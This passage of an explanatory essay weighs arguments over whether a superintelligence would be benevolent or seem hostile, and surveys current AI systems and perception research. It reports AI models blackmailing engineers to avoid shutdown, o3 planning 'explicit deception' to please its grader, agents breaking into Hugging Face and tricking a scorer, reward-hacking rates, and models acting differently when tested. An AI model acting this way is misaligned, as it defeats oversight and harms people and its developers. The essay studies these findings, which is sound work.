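His pessimism about solving the problem grew more slowly. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, recalls that when Yudkowsky's institute started in 2000, its supporters thought he might announce a solution any day. Over the years he became more impressed by how hard it is to define friendliness and to keep a machine friendly as it surpasses its makers. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, a colleague at the institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who disagree with the book, consider it the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom.

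Yudkowsky and Soares think a benevolent superintelligence is possible, although their book's title suggests otherwise. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page in their online supplement, accepts that people could one day learn to build a machine that wants to do what they mean. Bostrom suggested something similar in 1998. Another page, *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, endorses someday creating minds that surpass humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares object to attempting this now, in a race, with systems whose workings nobody understands. So two of the best-known pessimists accept that a superintelligence need not be hostile, and they disagree with optimists about how likely a benevolent one is.

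### Possible and likely

Arbital's encyclopedia-style article *Orthogonality Thesis* contrasts the thesis with "inevitablist" claims. One is that any AI, whatever its design, will end up pursuing only its own survival, which is close to the claim that a superintelligence must seem hostile. Another is that a machine told to make paperclips would find the goal stupid and decide to value all sapient life. The orthogonality thesis contradicts both, so it allows for a benevolent machine but gives no reason to expect one.

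It gives no reason to expect a harmful one either, although people often argue as if it did. The forum essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses some people who worry about AI of treating an unfriendly AI as likely rather than just possible, and Goertzel makes the same complaint about Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

The economist Bryan Caplan discussed this with Yudkowsky in 2016. Caplan agreed that AI is not "automatically nice" but called this a flimsy reason to worry, since no species is automatically nice. He argued that worry requires a real chance that AI will be dangerously nasty, which he found plausible only because governments would build nasty machines on purpose. But Caplan had also agreed that a paperclip machine could harm people without hating them. One of his readers pointed out that this suggests someone could build a dangerous machine by accident.

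The orthogonality thesis does not settle whether benevolence is likely, because that depends on which goals are easy to give a machine. Yudkowsky and Soares say so in *Orthogonality*, another page of their supplement. They are pessimistic mostly because they think the preferences training instils most easily are complex, strange and unintended, a claim for which the thesis provides no support.

### How close is close enough?

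Designers are unlikely to give a machine exactly the right goals, so the danger depends on how bad slightly wrong goals would be. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) points out that people's values already differ, and that even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how their thinking went. A range of values is therefore acceptable, and if a machine's values fell within it, letting the machine decide the future would be no worse than letting another person decide it.

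Grace also thinks training might produce values within this region. Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human value is fragile, because a machine with every human value except a desire for novelty might repeat the same perfect day for ever. Grace answers that faces are fragile in the same way. A face without a nose looks wrong, but image generators hardly ever leave out the nose. Someone who writes down human values from memory might forget boredom, but a system that learns from many examples makes smaller mistakes, and more examples make them smaller. She grants that a system might instead realise it was in training and pretend to have the values its developers wanted, in which case its real goals could be almost anything.

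The comparison with faces is good evidence that machines can learn something complicated without anyone defining it. But an image generator produces faces like those it has seen, whereas a planner searches for whatever scores highest by its own standard. The highest-scoring option may be far from any example, where a small error in the standard matters most. Someone with a slightly sweet tooth may stay healthy in a village with one beehive but not in a town with a supermarket. Yudkowsky and Soares make the related point that a machine can behave well in 95% of the situations its developers see without being 95% good. It will have many more options once it is superintelligent.

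How much a small error matters also depends on how hard the machine searches, and Grace doubts that a machine must search very hard. Convergent instrumental goals are most dangerous in an agent that always does whatever best serves its final goal. A thermostat also works towards a goal, but it doesn't gather resources to keep a room at the right temperature. Grace imagines machines between these extremes that make plans and forecasts to keep Walmart profitable, but never consider manipulating everyone's brains. Companies might prefer to buy these machines, since employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in surprising ways.

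Yudkowsky replied to such hopes in a 2024 essay. He wrote that if an AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. He argued that companies want machines that can cure cancer, which takes persistence, and that a more persistent machine will always bring in a little more profit. He added that even a lazy machine might build a hard-working one to save itself effort.

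This argument is convincing about what companies will try to sell, but less convincing that a machine that persists at one task must also want to control everything else. A surgeon, for example, can work relentlessly for ten hours and then go home. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay that responds to Yudkowsky and Soares, is somewhat more hopeful than they are that machines with alien motives would refuse chances to take power, but it still calls relying on such refusals "extremely dangerous".

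### Does understanding bring concern?

The British philosopher David Pearce thinks benevolence would come with intelligence, provided it was complete. In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, he argues that a mind that knows everything about nerves but not what pain feels like is ignorant of something real. People with mirror-touch synaesthesia feel a touch on their own body when they see someone else being touched. A superintelligence with a much more powerful version of this ability would feel everybody's pain as its own, so it would not hurt anyone wantonly. Pearce also considers selfishness a kind of ignorance, because it rests on the false impression that the world centres on oneself.

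The most serious objection is that a mind can know about suffering without being moved by it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a machine whose only goal is to make tiny titanium cubes. It could do very well on an ethics exam because it could work out which action was most moral, but it would still choose the action that produced the most cubes.

Pearce could reply that the exam tests the wrong knowledge, and that a machine that had felt the pain would care. One of his readers objected that this assumes the machine understands others as humans do, by reusing the machinery it uses to model itself. If it doesn't, it might predict people's suffering without feeling any of it. A defender answered that such a machine would not have full-spectrum intelligence, although it could still take over the world.

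That answer makes Pearce's conclusion true partly by definition, and the conclusion then doesn't cover the most worrying machines. Pearce accepts that an insentient machine could fill the world with bliss or misery without any insight into what it was doing. A company that wants a machine to design drugs needs accurate predictions and has no obvious reason to make sure the machine feels anything.

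Pearce's machine also might not favour humans. He finds it unclear why a benevolent superintelligence would want "omnivorous killer apes" to survive in their present form, and he suggests that it might turn a person's matter and energy into "a blissful smart angel". Many of the people concerned would consider this harm, although he would not.

### A little sunlight

A machine might spare humanity even if it cared about people only slightly, because people need so little. Suppose a superintelligence surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, a structure known as a Dyson shell, and has to decide whether to leave a gap for Earth. Earth's radius, *R*, is about 6.4 × 10⁶ metres, and its distance from the Sun, *d*, is about 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres. At that distance the Sun's light has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*², and Earth blocks a disc with an area of π*R*². The share that reaches Earth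 is therefore

π*R*² ÷ 4π*d*² = (*R* ÷ 2*d*)² ≈ 4.55 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion. The machine could keep people alive for even less, as the table shows. It takes the Sun's output as 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts.

| What the machine provides | Watts | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1 part in 2.2 billion |
| All the energy people now use | about 2 × 10¹³ | 1 part in 19 trillion |
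| The energy that eight billion human bodies run on | 8 × 10¹¹ | 1 part in 480 trillion |

Some enthusiasts for fast AI development conclude that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky answers that Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, has $170 billion and still won't send you $77, which is about the same fraction of his wealth as Earth's share of the Sun's light. Even an owner who can easily spare something has to want to give it away. This refutes any argument that relies on the size of the solar system alone.

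Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has a better argument, which is that the machine might want to make this gift. In a 2023 debate with Soares, he pointed out that people care a little about what weaker creatures want, even creatures that can do nothing for them. He thought humanity would devote far more than a millionth of its resources to this. Humans are our only example of a highly intelligent species, so it seemed odd to him to be confident that a machine would care less than a millionth as much as they do. Human kindness could be a rare accident of evolution, but developers are trying to produce kindness. Giving up so little would also hardly weaken the machine against competitors.

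At these levels, the exact fraction matters a lot. A machine that used a trillionth of the Sun's output for people would give them about 19 times as much energy as they use now, but less than a four-hundredth of the sunlight Earth receives. People could survive in an artificial habitat while the planet froze. If the machine used a billionth, it could leave Earth all of its sunlight and have more than half of that energy left over.

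Yudkowsky argues that building a machine that cares a little is as hard as building one that cares completely. In a question-and-answer session for the podcast Bankless, he compared it to a computer that runs an old operating system most of the time and Windows 11 now and then, which still requires someone to write all of Windows 11. This would settle the matter if kindness had to be designed deliberately, but nobody designed human kindness, and Christiano argues that a machine might acquire a little of it just as haphazardly.

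Yudkowsky has also listed accidents of human history that he thinks made people kind, such as trading favours, living near relatives, and understanding others by imagining oneself in their place. Christiano replied that if so many things contribute to kindness, other minds will probably have some of them or something similar. Developers reward AI systems for treating people well, for instance, and train them to imitate people, many of whom are kind. Christiano was more persuaded by Yudkowsky's point that evolution mostly finished shaping human instincts before people were clever enough to see when kindness didn't benefit them, whereas developers will keep training a machine as it becomes more intelligent. If kindness ever made the machine do much worse in training, the training might eventually remove that kindness.

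Soares thought even a machine with some concern for people would probably care in the wrong way. There are many ways to give people what they want, and most could go badly. The supplement's examples include a machine that grants every wish until somebody wishes for the end of humanity, and one that enforces the moral standards of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. A machine's other preferences could also distort its concern. People who love nature might still get rid of parasites that eat animals alive, and a machine that was fond of people might similarly want to change them.

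Christiano answered that decent helpers ask those they help what they want. If people tried to help a weaker species and it hated the result, they would stop and try something else. Soares replied that the creatures might agree to every step and still end up with an outcome they would never have chosen at the start, though he became somewhat more open to the possibility that a machine would reshape people instead of killing them.

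Christiano's argument seems strong enough to rule out near certainty that everyone would die, but it is a poor reason for calm. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. The machine may also have to give up much more to spare people at the beginning than the table suggests, because it will not yet have the Sun, and Earth may be nearly all it has. In the Bankless session, Yudkowsky pointed out that a machine could start colonising the universe slightly earlier if it used up the energy on Earth's surface first. A very small concern for people might not be enough to make it wait.

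### The Meta-Golden Rule

A machine that didn't care about people might still spare them out of self-interest, because it could one day meet a mind superior to itself and want the same treatment. The British mathematician I. J. Good, who predicted in the 1960s that intelligent machines would design still better ones, proposed a "Meta-Golden Rule". Vinge (1993), in his essay on the Singularity, paraphrases it as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge calls the idea wonderful and paradoxical, but says most of his friends don't believe it, because its payoff is so hard to spell out.

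Suppose a superintelligence could lose everything to a stronger one, which might come from another star or be its own successor. Leaving Earth its sunlight means giving up one part in 2.2 billion of what the superintelligence has. By a simple calculation of expected gain, this is worthwhile if the chance that it will save the superintelligence from the stronger one is greater than one in 2.2 billion.

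But a calculation with such tiny probabilities can support almost any conclusion. The stronger mind might instead despise waste and punish a machine that had left a planet unused. Sparing Earth is worthwhile only if the first possibility is more likely than the second by at least one in 2.2 billion, and nobody has any evidence about either.

It is also unclear why the stronger mind would care how anyone had treated humans. It might follow the rule because it feared a superior of its own, but the strongest mind would have no reason to follow it if it knew it had no superior. The next strongest would then have nothing to gain from following the rule either, and so on down to the machine deciding about Earth. Cooperation in a long series of trades can break down in the same way when both sides know which trade is the last. The rule can survive if no mind is ever sure that it is the strongest,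 but each would still have to learn how the others had behaved and treat them accordingly.

Like Hendrycks, Yudkowsky expects mutual advantage to protect only those who have something to offer or can do harm. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he adds that somebody has to build in any friendship that outlasts the advantage. Good's rule is meant to extend mutual advantage beyond equals by adding a third party, but nobody has seen this third party, so the rule gives a superintelligence only a weak reason to be kind.

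Vinge suggests that if people could follow the rule, that might be some evidence of how plausible such kindness is in the universe. By that test, people's treatment of mountain gorillas is mildly encouraging, but their treatment of farm chickens is not.

### Would it last?

*Creating Friendly AI* contains a precursor to Hinton's argument that a caring machine would choose to keep caring. Yudkowsky's example is a machine that has learned that hitting back sometimes serves its goals. It could make retaliation an instinct instead of working out each time whether it helps. People need such instincts because nerve cells fire at most about 200 times a second, and someone who stops to reason may get hit again. A computer would save almost no time with the instinct and would sometimes hit back when this damaged its other goals, which is a bad trade by its present standards. A friendly machine would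 likewise refuse to give up its friendliness for a small gain in speed.

He gives the same answer to the fear that a machine would rewire itself for endless pleasure. If the machine cares about people and imagines itself blissful and idle while they starve, it will see that state as a malfunction to avoid.

Yet he and Soares doubt that a concern for people would survive once a young AI began to reflect on and change itself. The two positions are compatible if the AI's goals conflict with one another. A machine with one clear goal can test every change against it, but a machine with many conflicting preferences has to revise some of them, and a slight concern for people could lose out to the others.

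Grace shows how unpredictable such revisions might be. In her example, a machine prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that its ranking of oranges and pears is inconsistent, so it decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular. Grace uses this to question whether machines that try to make their own goals consistent must become single-minded. The example should also worry anyone who hopes that a machine's kindness will survive such revisions.

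Machines that keep their concern for humans may still face rivals that never had any. Vinge thought that any rules strict enough to restrain a superhuman machine would also make it less able than unrestricted ones, so competition would favour the dangerous models. But if kindness only requires leaving Earth its sunlight, the disadvantage is minute. In the earlier illustration, where the helpers gave up a full percentage point of growth, the growers caught up after about 503 periods. If the helpers give up only one part in 2.2 billion of their growth, the growers need about 110 billion periods, which is some 300 million years even if a period lasts only a day.

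A slight concern for people is therefore at greater risk in the early stages than in a slow takeover of this kind, because restraint means giving up more early on. *On Eating the Sun*, a forum essay, argues that competing agents would have a strong incentive to turn the Sun into machines quickly, since more machines bring a competitive advantage. The same incentive applies to Earth, which is closer. The helpers would also have to defend Earth, since a single grower could take it apart even if they left it alone. That defense could take far more resources than leaving Earth its sunlight.

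In 2001, Yudkowsky still proposed building the friendly machine first, the plan Leitl had described as a "pet god". Even if selfish machines were more efficient, he wrote, a responsible builder should accept the loss of efficiency. Afterwards, people could safely build almost any kind of mind they liked. This could solve the problem of rivals only if the friendly machine was far enough ahead to stop them. Developers who take the time to make a machine friendly are less likely to finish first, unless the others agree to wait.

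## AI systems now in use

Several companies already train AI systems to be helpful and sell them to the public. The systems of 2026 outperform the best humans at some things. They are not superintelligences, which would do so at nearly everything, but they are a partial test of whether people can build goodwill into a machine and whether a machine that beats experts must seem hostile.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By July someone had used Anthropic's model Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to check but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

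At the end of September, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its "DevDay 2026 Recap". Two months earlier, The Information had reported that ChatGPT alone had close to a billion. These systems exceed human ability in some fields, and people still find them helpful every day, even if many of the same people are uneasy about AI in general. The companies behind them compete fiercely, so market competition does not always produce something that looks like an enemy. Popularity is weak evidence of goodwill, though, because people also use harmful products such as cigarettes every day.

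### Training a character

Developers start with a *base model*, a language model that has so far only learned to continue human writing. According to Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, a base model has no default personality and imitates whoever seems to have written the text it is given. One such model identified a journalist from 143 words of an article newer than the model.

Human writing contains many villains, and a model can imitate them. In February 2024 a user told Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, that they disliked its new name, SupremacyAGI, and the law that required them to worship it. Neither existed, but when other people sent the same message, Copilot often replied that it was their superior and master. It threatened one of them with "pain, torture, and death". Copilot was far less capable than the models of 2026, and its hostility came from a role that the message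 suggested. Microsoft fixed the problem within days.

Further training teaches a model to play one character consistently, usually a friendly assistant. In training on human feedback, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the first model so that the second gives its answers high scores. In training on AI feedback, another model makes many of these comparisons, guided by written principles.

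Anthropic calls its principles for its model Claude a constitution. RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* explains that the May 2023 version drew on sources as different as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, and that Anthropic used samples of it to produce training data. A much longer version followed in January 2026. In it, Anthropic gives reasons as well as rules and hopes that Claude will help people because it cares about them. But for now it asks Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight over its other ethical values. This approach combines Hinton's hope for a caring machine with something like LeCun's guardrail, in case the caring is faulty.

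AI models seem to behave better when they are taught the reasons for good behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how models from across the industry sometimes did terrible things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown. Chloe Li and colleagues trained two open models on documents that explained the values behind good behaviour before showing them examples of it. In dilemmas of this kind, the average rate of misconduct fell from 54% to 7% in one model and from 68% to 5% in the other, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*. The researchers have not tested whether the improvement would last through *reinforcement learning*, in which developers reward a model for its results.

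Li's team also trained two identical models on documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently. One model's documents attributed them to pro-American values, and the other's to a concern for affordability. The team then trained both models on the same statements of these preferences, such as liking cream cheese and disliking Brie de Meaux. Afterward, the first model took pro-American positions on policy, while the second preferred affordable products in art and fashion. Questions about cheese alone would not have revealed this difference in values.

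A model that learns good or bad conduct on one kind of task can show it on very different ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a 2025 experiment in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to give malicious advice on other subjects. It suggested, for example, that a bored user try expired medicines. Yudkowsky and others thought this might be very good news, because a few lessons in goodness might spread just as widely.

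OpenAI researchers have since tried this by adding a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness, fairness and concern for human well-being. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, and training on health conversations alone also improved its results on tests for cheating and deception. The improved model was also harder to corrupt with hostile prompts. This is good evidence that training can produce something broader than a list of approved answers. But a model that had only become more inclined to do well on tests might have improved on these benchmarks in much the same way.

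### Pleasing the grader

In reinforcement learning, a *grader*, usually another program, decides how much reward an answer earns. A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend will behave the same as one whose goal is to satisfy the grader, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

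Researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of a version and trained both on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, while the other learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no examples of AI behaviour to imitate.

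Each copy then got a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. It could either keep the promise or finish the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

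The odds of breaking the promise are the chance of breaking it divided by the chance of keeping it. For the late version, the odds are 0.87 ÷ 0.13, or 6.7, in one case and 0.09 ÷ 0.91, or 0.099, in the other. They are about 68 times higher in the first case. By this measure, beliefs about the grader mattered far more to the late version than to the early one. A second test, in which a model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

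Before it learned anything from the documents, the late version already broke its promise slightly more than 87% of the time. The documents made it honest only when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and in that case it also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. In an example the researchers picked out, a copy recalled that the leadership condemned lying, worked out that the grader would fail an honest answer, described its plan as "explicit deception", and then broke its promise.

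The study's main experiments dealt with matters of taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Højmark and colleagues compared four versions of o3 on 14 sets of programming tasks in which the grader's supposed preference conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The grader's influence grew over the course of training, but the results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two of the other parties. This difference suggests that later versions had not simply absorbed the documents better.

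The evidence comes from a single training run, and the versions studied, unlike the o3 that people used, had no safety training. On 4 December 2026 a student on an AI safety course published an attempt to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect (vigji, 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). So reinforcement learning can make a model care more about its grader, but apparently not always.

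### How a trait spreads in training

Reinforcement learning resembles natural selection among a model's answers, because answers that earn more reward become more likely. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolving populations. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in a trait's share = Cov(reward, trait) ÷ average reward

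Cov, the covariance, is positive if answers with the trait tend to get more reward than answers without it, even if the trait itself isn't rewarded. In a simulation, the researchers left a trait out of the reward but made it correlate with good answers, and it spread. When they made it correlate with bad answers, it became less common.

Suppose 1% of a model's answers involve reasoning about what its grader wants, and that these answers succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 50% of the time. If each round of training makes answers more common in proportion to their success, the first round raises the share from 1% to 1.2%. But the ratio of these answers to the others grows by a factor of 1.2 every round, so they make up about half of all answers after 25 rounds and 99% after 50. This can happen without anyone intending or noticing it. Consideration for others could spread in the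 same way if considerate answers tended to be better. Either trait would have to appear in some answers before training could spread it.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a more general framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. It predicts that spreading the same amount of computing over more varied tasks will favour strategies that work on all of them, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, suggests the same. As tasks become more varied, a trick for one kind of puzzle gets less practice, while working out what the grader rewards remains useful on every task. Developers need varied training to make a model good at many things, so the prediction, if correct, would weaken the hope that broader ability will bring better motives.

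Heylighen argued that selection by users makes language models submissive. The o3 experiment suggests that a model can become submissive to its grader and still deceive the supervisor it is talking to.

### Harm without ill will

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI for six days. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*,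 adds that the agents spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting cheats.

None of this required any ill will towards Hugging Face, which the agents treated much as the builder treated the ants' nest. But the break-in must have looked like an enemy attack to the company, which makes the incident the best example so far of a machine's indifference being mistaken for hostility. The conclusion about the agents' motive is less certain than their number, because it rests partly on their transcripts, and 7% of those the investigators examined were fake.

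Capability alone does not explain why models cheat. Gray Swan, an AI security company, compared how often current models break the rules to get a higher score without doing the task. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the strongest models in the world, so if capability alone made models cheat, they should have had some of the highest rates.

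A team of well-behaved agents can also do harm that one of its members, working alone, would have prevented. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and any sepsis patient the program discharged would die. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

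No program could both keep to the budget and catch 95% of sepsis cases, so the agents had to put either the budget or patients' lives first. In the test group of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis. The budget covered treatment for at most 14 people, so even a perfect program would miss half the cases if it kept to the budget. Catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, which would bring the average cost to $1,445.

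In some runs a single agent did the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. In a group with 28 cases, that is about 16 more deaths, though the patients existed only as records. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 but only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model.

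On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So the gap did not grow steadily with ability, and one could not have predicted a team's conduct from a single agent's.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the harm to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied in human bystanders since the 1960s. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the work. They were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it would let patients die, and try to fix it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less on the news task.

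Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of safety, with permission to change anyone's work. The results show that giving each agent good values may not be enough when many agents work together. The agents may still have cared about patients, since kind people also stand by when they think a problem is somebody else's job.

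### Concern or reward?

These systems may be helpful in everyday use because training gave them something like real concern for people, or because it taught them to do whatever earned reward while people could check the result. The late version of o3 fits the second explanation, since its honesty depended on what it thought the grader wanted.

Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, including impossible ones that encouraged cheating. Astral Codex Ten reports that the resulting model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated readily on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the ordinary model on requests unrelated to grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, for example, and would not escape to the open internet when someone tried to persuade it to. But it would do such things when the researchers told it that it would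 be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

A model that cared only about reward would have had no obvious reason to refuse when nobody was grading, and one that cared deeply about people shouldn't have changed its mind when it saw a grader. The model may have learned one character for tests and another for conversation, or its refusals may have been habits left over from earlier training that involved neither concern nor calculation. A habit of kindness would work almost as well as concern in familiar situations, but a superintelligence would meet many situations that its training had never covered.

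A model's kindness is not necessarily false just because rewards produced it. Children learn to share partly because adults praise them for it, and many still share when no adult is in the room. The important question is whether a model still treats people well when it believes that doing so has no consequences for itself.

Ordinary use, such as help with a spreadsheet, provides some evidence of how models behave when they are not being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports on models that often reason about how they are being tested. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. One would expect the opposite from a model that behaves well only when tested, and OpenAI's researchers found the result somewhat surprising. But companies also monitor real use, and a model may know that. The same page warns that more capable models get better at recognising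 artificial tests, so evidence from tests may become less reliable as it becomes more important.

### Good conduct under supervision

The record of current AI systems is a good sign, but it does not show how they would behave without human control. Microsoft could change Copilot within days, and developers can retrain or withdraw a model that misbehaves. People also run the power stations and data centres on which the models depend. Even a purely selfish machine might benefit from being helpful in this position.

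The systems also lack the broad superiority that the claim is about. Being able to settle a conjecture in geometry does not make a model able to resist a government or manage without human labour. The model's good conduct does refute the idea that outperforming experts in some fields makes a machine seem hostile. But helpful use under present conditions cannot show whether the machine would still behave well once people could no longer correct it.

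Motives are also much harder to verify than mathematics. Anyone with the right training can check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, but nobody has a comparable way to check whether a model cares about people. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations work inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, was to send six people for four months to find out whether the models might secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

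By early December the two sides were arguing in public. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, accused OpenAI of limiting the evaluation to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the offer, that it covered the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused. Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, thought the access was insufficient and that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

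## Why a benevolent superior can still look hostile

People will form an opinion of a superintelligence long before anyone can inspect its motives. They might mistake a benevolent mind for an enemy, as a gorilla presumably does when a vet darts it, or trust a dangerous one, as Harold Shipman's patients trusted him. The last step of the argument for hostility assumes that people recognise a threat when they meet one, but whether they do depends on how they judge others' intentions.

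### Warmth and competence

Psychologists often explain this with the *stereotype content model*. In *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*, Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002) proposed that people judge a social group by whether it means well and whether it can act on its intentions, which they call warmth and competence. People often rate a group high on one and low on the other, and each combination tends to go with its own emotion.

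| | Low competence | High competence |
|---|---|---|
| High warmth | Pity, for example towards elderly people | Admiration, for example towards one's own group |
| Low warmth | Contempt, for example towards people on welfare | Envy, for example towards the rich |

According to the model, people think a group is competent if it has high status, and cold if it competes with them. Superior ability alone should therefore not make anyone look hostile. Most patients assume that a surgeon knows far more than they do, and they don't mind, because the surgeon's skill takes nothing from them. They may think much worse of an equally able person who is competing for their job.

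In 2009 Peter Caprariello, Amy Cuddy and Susan Fiske used descriptions of an invented immigrant group to test whether status and competition affect how people judge a group. Readers expected the group to be competent if it was described as having high status, and less warm if it was going to compete for resources. The link between competition and coldness is usually weaker than the link between status and competence. In 2015 Nicolas Kervyn, Fiske and Vincent Yzerbyt predicted perceived warmth better when they considered conflicts over values as well as resources. A machine that took nothing from people might therefore still seem cold if its values were strange.

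Fiske and colleagues measured competition partly by asking whether more power for a group would mean less power for people like the respondent. Most people would probably say yes about a superintelligence, however kind it was.

### When the other party is a machine

Recent experiments mostly support the idea that competence alone doesn't make a machine seem cold. *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026) varied how competent an AI manager's face looked. This significantly affected how warm people found male faces, but not female or neutral ones. However, warmth was a secondary question, and the study tested competent-looking faces rather than a mind that outperforms everyone.

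*From tools to thieves* (2025) collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans over a year and used language models to score the warmth and competence each one implied. Americans generally saw AI as both warm and competent, and its warmth score rose by 41% during the year. AI was also becoming more capable, so its growing ability did not stop people from finding it friendlier, although they were judging products that anyone could close.

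People think less of a message when they believe a machine wrote it. In 2025 Matan Rubin and colleagues published nine studies in which 6,282 participants described an emotional experience and received a sympathetic reply. A language model wrote the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive. The difference came mostly from replies that claimed to share the participant's feelings. People may be right to discount such claims from a machine, since it may have no feelings to share.

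The opposite mistake is also easy to produce. In four experiments with 556 participants in 2025, Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues showed people written replies to someone describing a difficult experience. Participants found the AI's replies more compassionate than those of humans, including trained crisis-line workers, even when they knew which were which. Myra Cheng and colleagues found that the AI models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments with 1,604 participants, people trusted a flattering model more, although it left them less willing to make up after a quarrel. A machine that tells someone to apologise may be a better friend than one that flatters them, yet seem colder.

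Earlier experiments suggest that people care a lot about whose interests a machine serves and whether it obeys. In 2023 Kevin McKee, Xuechunzi Bai and Fiske reported that participants in nine studies, 3,300 people in total, saw AI systems as warmer when the systems' interests matched human ones. In 2017 Jakub Złotowski and colleagues showed people videos of robots. Viewers who learned that the robots could ignore human commands found them more threatening than did viewers who saw robots that had to obey.

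People can also react worse to a machine they believe is more capable. In a 2016 study by Kumar Yogeeswaran and colleagues, participants who were told that new robots could outperform humans felt more threatened if the robot they saw looked almost exactly like a person. In 2020 Pranav Khadpe and colleagues had 260 people work with a supposed AI assistant that was secretly operated by a human. People judged it more favourably if its description suggested low competence, perhaps because it then exceeded their expectations. None of these participants depended on the machine for anything, so the experiments can't show how people would feel about one they could not switch off, though Złotowski's result suggests that they would not like it.

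### What people say they fear

Polls find that many people fear AI, but the questions are rarely about hostility. In 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults, Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 4,446, and the polling company YouGov asked Americans about human extinction.

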